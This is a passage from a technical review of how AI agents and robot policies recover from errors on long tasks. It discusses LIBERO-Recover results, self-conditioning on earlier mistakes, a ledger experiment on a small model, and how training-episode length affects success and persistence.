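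Four people then steered the simulated robot out of 413 failure scenarios and recorded 3,184 recoveries. Liu and colleagues added these to the usual training data for two models. The table shows each model's success averaged over four sets of tasks.

| Model and training data | From failure states | From ordinary starts |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5, usual data | 17.8% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.5, with recoveries | 21.2% | 87.2% |
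| OpenVLA-OFT, usual data | 23.0% | 97.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, with recoveries | 25.4% | 96.6% |

(The text of the paper gives 20.8% for OpenVLA-OFT before recovery training, but the four results in its table average 23.0%.)

Liu and colleagues conclude that the learned recovery doesn't transfer well to failures during ordinary tasks. They suggest that a model may learn how to act from a failed state without learning to recognise that it has entered one.

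That explanation isn't necessary, because the expected gain was tiny. GR00T originally failed 13.5% of ordinary runs. If it recovered from 17.8% of its serious errors, then about 16.4% of runs contained a serious error (0.135 / 0.822). Raising the recovery rate to 21.2% should cut failures to 12.9%, for a success rate of 87.1%. The measured rate was 87.2%. For OpenVLA-OFT, the same calculation predicts a gain of about 0.1 percentage points, too small to detect in this test.

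This estimate assumes that the failure scenarios are as hard as the errors each model makes in its own runs, which may not be true. It still shows that LIBERO is a weak test of whether the learned recovery carries over, because a model that already succeeds in nearly every run has few errors to recover from. Longer tasks would produce more errors, but a gain of 3 points in recovery would still help little. If GR00T had to complete ten such tasks in a row at these success rates, its chance of finishing all ten would rise from 23% to 25%.

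The two robotics studies don't contradict each other, because their models and training differed. ERR-Bench began with a model that completed a fifth of its tasks and raised the rate of corrected errors by 23 points. That model tried repairs itself, received a reward for those that worked, and chose among four kinds of action. LIBERO-Recover began with models that rarely failed and raised recovery by 2 to 3 points. Those models learned by copying people and had to control the arm's movements directly.

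### What long tasks add

A longer task gives an agent more chances to make the same mistakes and makes errors harder to repair. The takeover tests showed that some errors stay hidden, and by the time they surface, the agent may have built a lot of work on them. It may also no longer be able to see the evidence it needs to trace an error.

In their survey of long tasks, Chen and colleagues separate three things that people often confuse: the number of steps in a task, the amount of text a model can read at once, and the information a system keeps between steps or sessions. A test can be long in one sense and short in another. If the harness replaces old steps with summaries, an agent can work for hundreds of steps with a short context, but it can't find a mistake that the summary left out. Recovery training that always shows the full history wouldn't prepare an agent for these omissions.

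Restoring the lost information can help as much as training. Liu and colleagues gave their robot models an image of the scene at the start of the task to compare with the current one. With this image, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from failure states rose from 23.0% to 26.8%, a larger gain than it got from training on the recovery demonstrations. GR00T gained less from the image than from the demonstrations.

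Information can also become harder for a model to use while it is still in the context. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off, a ledger task of 400 easy steps. At each step the model received a record with a code and two numbers. It had to add the numbers, increase a counter by one and report whether the code had appeared before. Every earlier record was still in its context.

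The model's error rate in recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. It still recognised codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier as well as in the first half. But it missed 20 of 80 codes that had appeared 150 steps earlier, and it reported new codes as repeats 39 times in the second half, up from once in the first. A short episode could not have exposed these problems because it ends before the model has to recall a code from 150 steps earlier.

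The counter was correct in all 8,000 steps, but the model couldn't repair it once it was wrong. In separate runs of 200 steps, Serval secretly added 10 to one of the counter's values about halfway through. In all 20 runs, the model went on counting from the wrong number. Each new value was correct given the one before it, so no single step looked wrong. When each message included the last valid count, the model returned to the right value within two steps in every run.

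Training may not be the best remedy for an error like this. To detect it without a reminder, the model would have to recount more than a hundred records, and few agents could practically do that at every step. A harness that keeps the count outside the model could supply the reminder with little computation. The experiment tested one small model, and the reminders came from a program that already had the correct answer.

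### Past errors that lead to new ones

In the simple formula for long tasks, an error does no harm once the agent has repaired it. This may not hold for language models. Sinha and colleagues found that a model makes more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier ones, an effect they call self-conditioning.

The task requires no planning. The model receives a dictionary that maps words to numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn it gets one word and adds that word's number to a running sum. Almost all the models tested got the first turn right nearly every time. But without thinking, even Qwen3-32B had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

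Models might do worse simply because the context gets longer, or because it fills up with errors. To separate these explanations, the researchers replaced each model's earlier answers with artificial ones, set the share of wrong answers, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous sum, even if that sum was wrong.

With an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Larger models lost less accuracy, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, even for the largest models, including Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3. One explanation is that a language model learns to produce likely continuations of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

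Models that think before answering avoided the effect. At turn 100, the accuracy of Qwen3's thinking models was the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have taught these models to produce the right answer rather than a likely continuation. The harness also removes the thinking from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn afresh, and its reasoning didn't refer to its earlier answers. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step or check their answers did not remove the effect, but removing earlier turns from the context reduced it.

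Self-conditioning makes recovery less valuable than the simple formula suggests if the record of a repaired error stays in the context. Take the earlier example of a 200-step task with a 1% chance of a serious slip per step, where the agent repairs 80% of its slips. The formula gives a 67% chance of success. Now suppose that after the first repaired slip, the chance of another doubles to 2% per step. The chance of success becomes

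0.99²⁰⁰ + 0.008 × (0.996²⁰⁰ − 0.99²⁰⁰) / (0.996 − 0.99) ≈ 55%

The first term covers runs with no slip. The second covers runs in which the agent slips at some point, repairs the damage and then completes the remaining steps despite the higher error rate. The doubling is an assumption for illustration, because the experiment used histories with uncorrected errors, and a visible correction might reduce the harm.

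In principle, recovery training should reduce self-conditioning, because it teaches the model to follow a mistake with a correct action. But many training prefixes contain only one error, sometimes because researchers deliberately corrected the others. A model trained on such prefixes may still do badly when its history contains twenty errors. Researchers could test this with little effort by repeating the experiment of Sinha and colleagues before and after recovery training.

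The result is also limited because adding up numbers offers no chance to investigate or undo anything, and the measure of success gives no credit for correcting an earlier sum. Sinha and colleagues report self-conditioning in more realistic tests too, including ALFWorld's household chores. But most current agents think before they act, so the effect may be weaker in them than in models that answer at once. Thinking reduces the effect less when an agent needs its earlier answers. An agent editing a workbook, for example, can't ignore what it did before, because its earlier actions determine what is in the file.

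### Experiments that vary the length of training

A few recent studies compare models trained on tasks of different lengths. The clearest result comes from *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), which fine-tuned a model with 1.7 billion parameters on simulated workflows. After training on 4-step workflows, the model completed all 20 test workflows with 4 steps, 5 of 20 with 8 steps, and none of 20 with 16 steps. Training on the longer workflows raised the 8-step score to 20 and the 16-step score to 17.

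Accumulating errors can't explain such a drop. If the model had a constant chance of failure at each step, a success rate of 25% over 8 steps would imply 50% over 4 steps, not 100%. Something about the longer workflows was new to the model. This is a warning for short-episode training in general, but the experiment taught ordinary workflows without any practice in recovery. Error repair might carry over to longer tasks more easily than following a procedure, since the right repair often depends on the current state and not on how many steps came before. But it might carry over less easily if the agent has to search a long history for the cause of the error.

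Training length also affects how long an agent keeps trying. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* compares command-line agents trained at lengths labelled from 4K to 16K. The 4K agents gave up too early. The 16K agents were the most persistent on tasks that required recovery, but they also kept working on tasks they had already solved. On a simple web-scraping task, they often wrote a working script, noticed a small formatting problem and broke the script while trying to fix it. On a text-editing task, the 8K agent succeeded in five of eight attempts with about 13 turns per run, and the 16K agent succeeded in three of eight with about 23.

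This comparison is imprecise because it uses only eight attempts per task, but it bears directly on recovery. Short training may teach an agent to stop before a difficult repair is complete, while very long training may teach it to keep repairing things that already work. The second problem resembles the over-reflection in RoTS, where too many examples of correction made an agent undo good work. The best length seems to be in between, at about 12K in this study, and probably varies by task. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) reports that longer training episodes helped on AppWorld, where agents work across several apps, but hurt on BFCL, where they made training unstable.

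Even when a method helps overall, its benefit may shrink as tasks get longer. *SERO* (2026), which trains agents on continuations supplied by an oracle, breaks down its ALFWorld results by the length of an expert's plan. In familiar settings, success rose by 8.3 points on tasks that take an expert up to five steps, but by only 0.1 points on those that take seven or more. In new settings, the gains were 6.2 and 3.8 points. This is weak evidence that the benefit fades, because results for the longest tasks varied a lot between runs and a seven-step task is still fairly short. The study also didn't vary the length of the training episodes.

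*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) argues that failures on long tasks are a separate generalisation problem, and that longer training examples alone are unlikely to solve it. The workflow experiment supports the first claim but is evidence against the second, because training on 16-step workflows did teach the model to complete them. Neither result shows what would happen at 200 steps, where full-length examples are expensive.

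None of these experiments isolates the effect of short recovery training on long tasks. The RoTS experiment varied the length of repairs and found that five steps gave most of the benefit, but it tested agents no more than five steps after a mistake. An experiment to isolate this effect would train copies of one model on repairs that stop after, for example, 5, 20 and 60 steps, with the same total budget. It would then give each copy new tasks of several hundred steps from a clean start, and count how many of its own errors the copy repaired.
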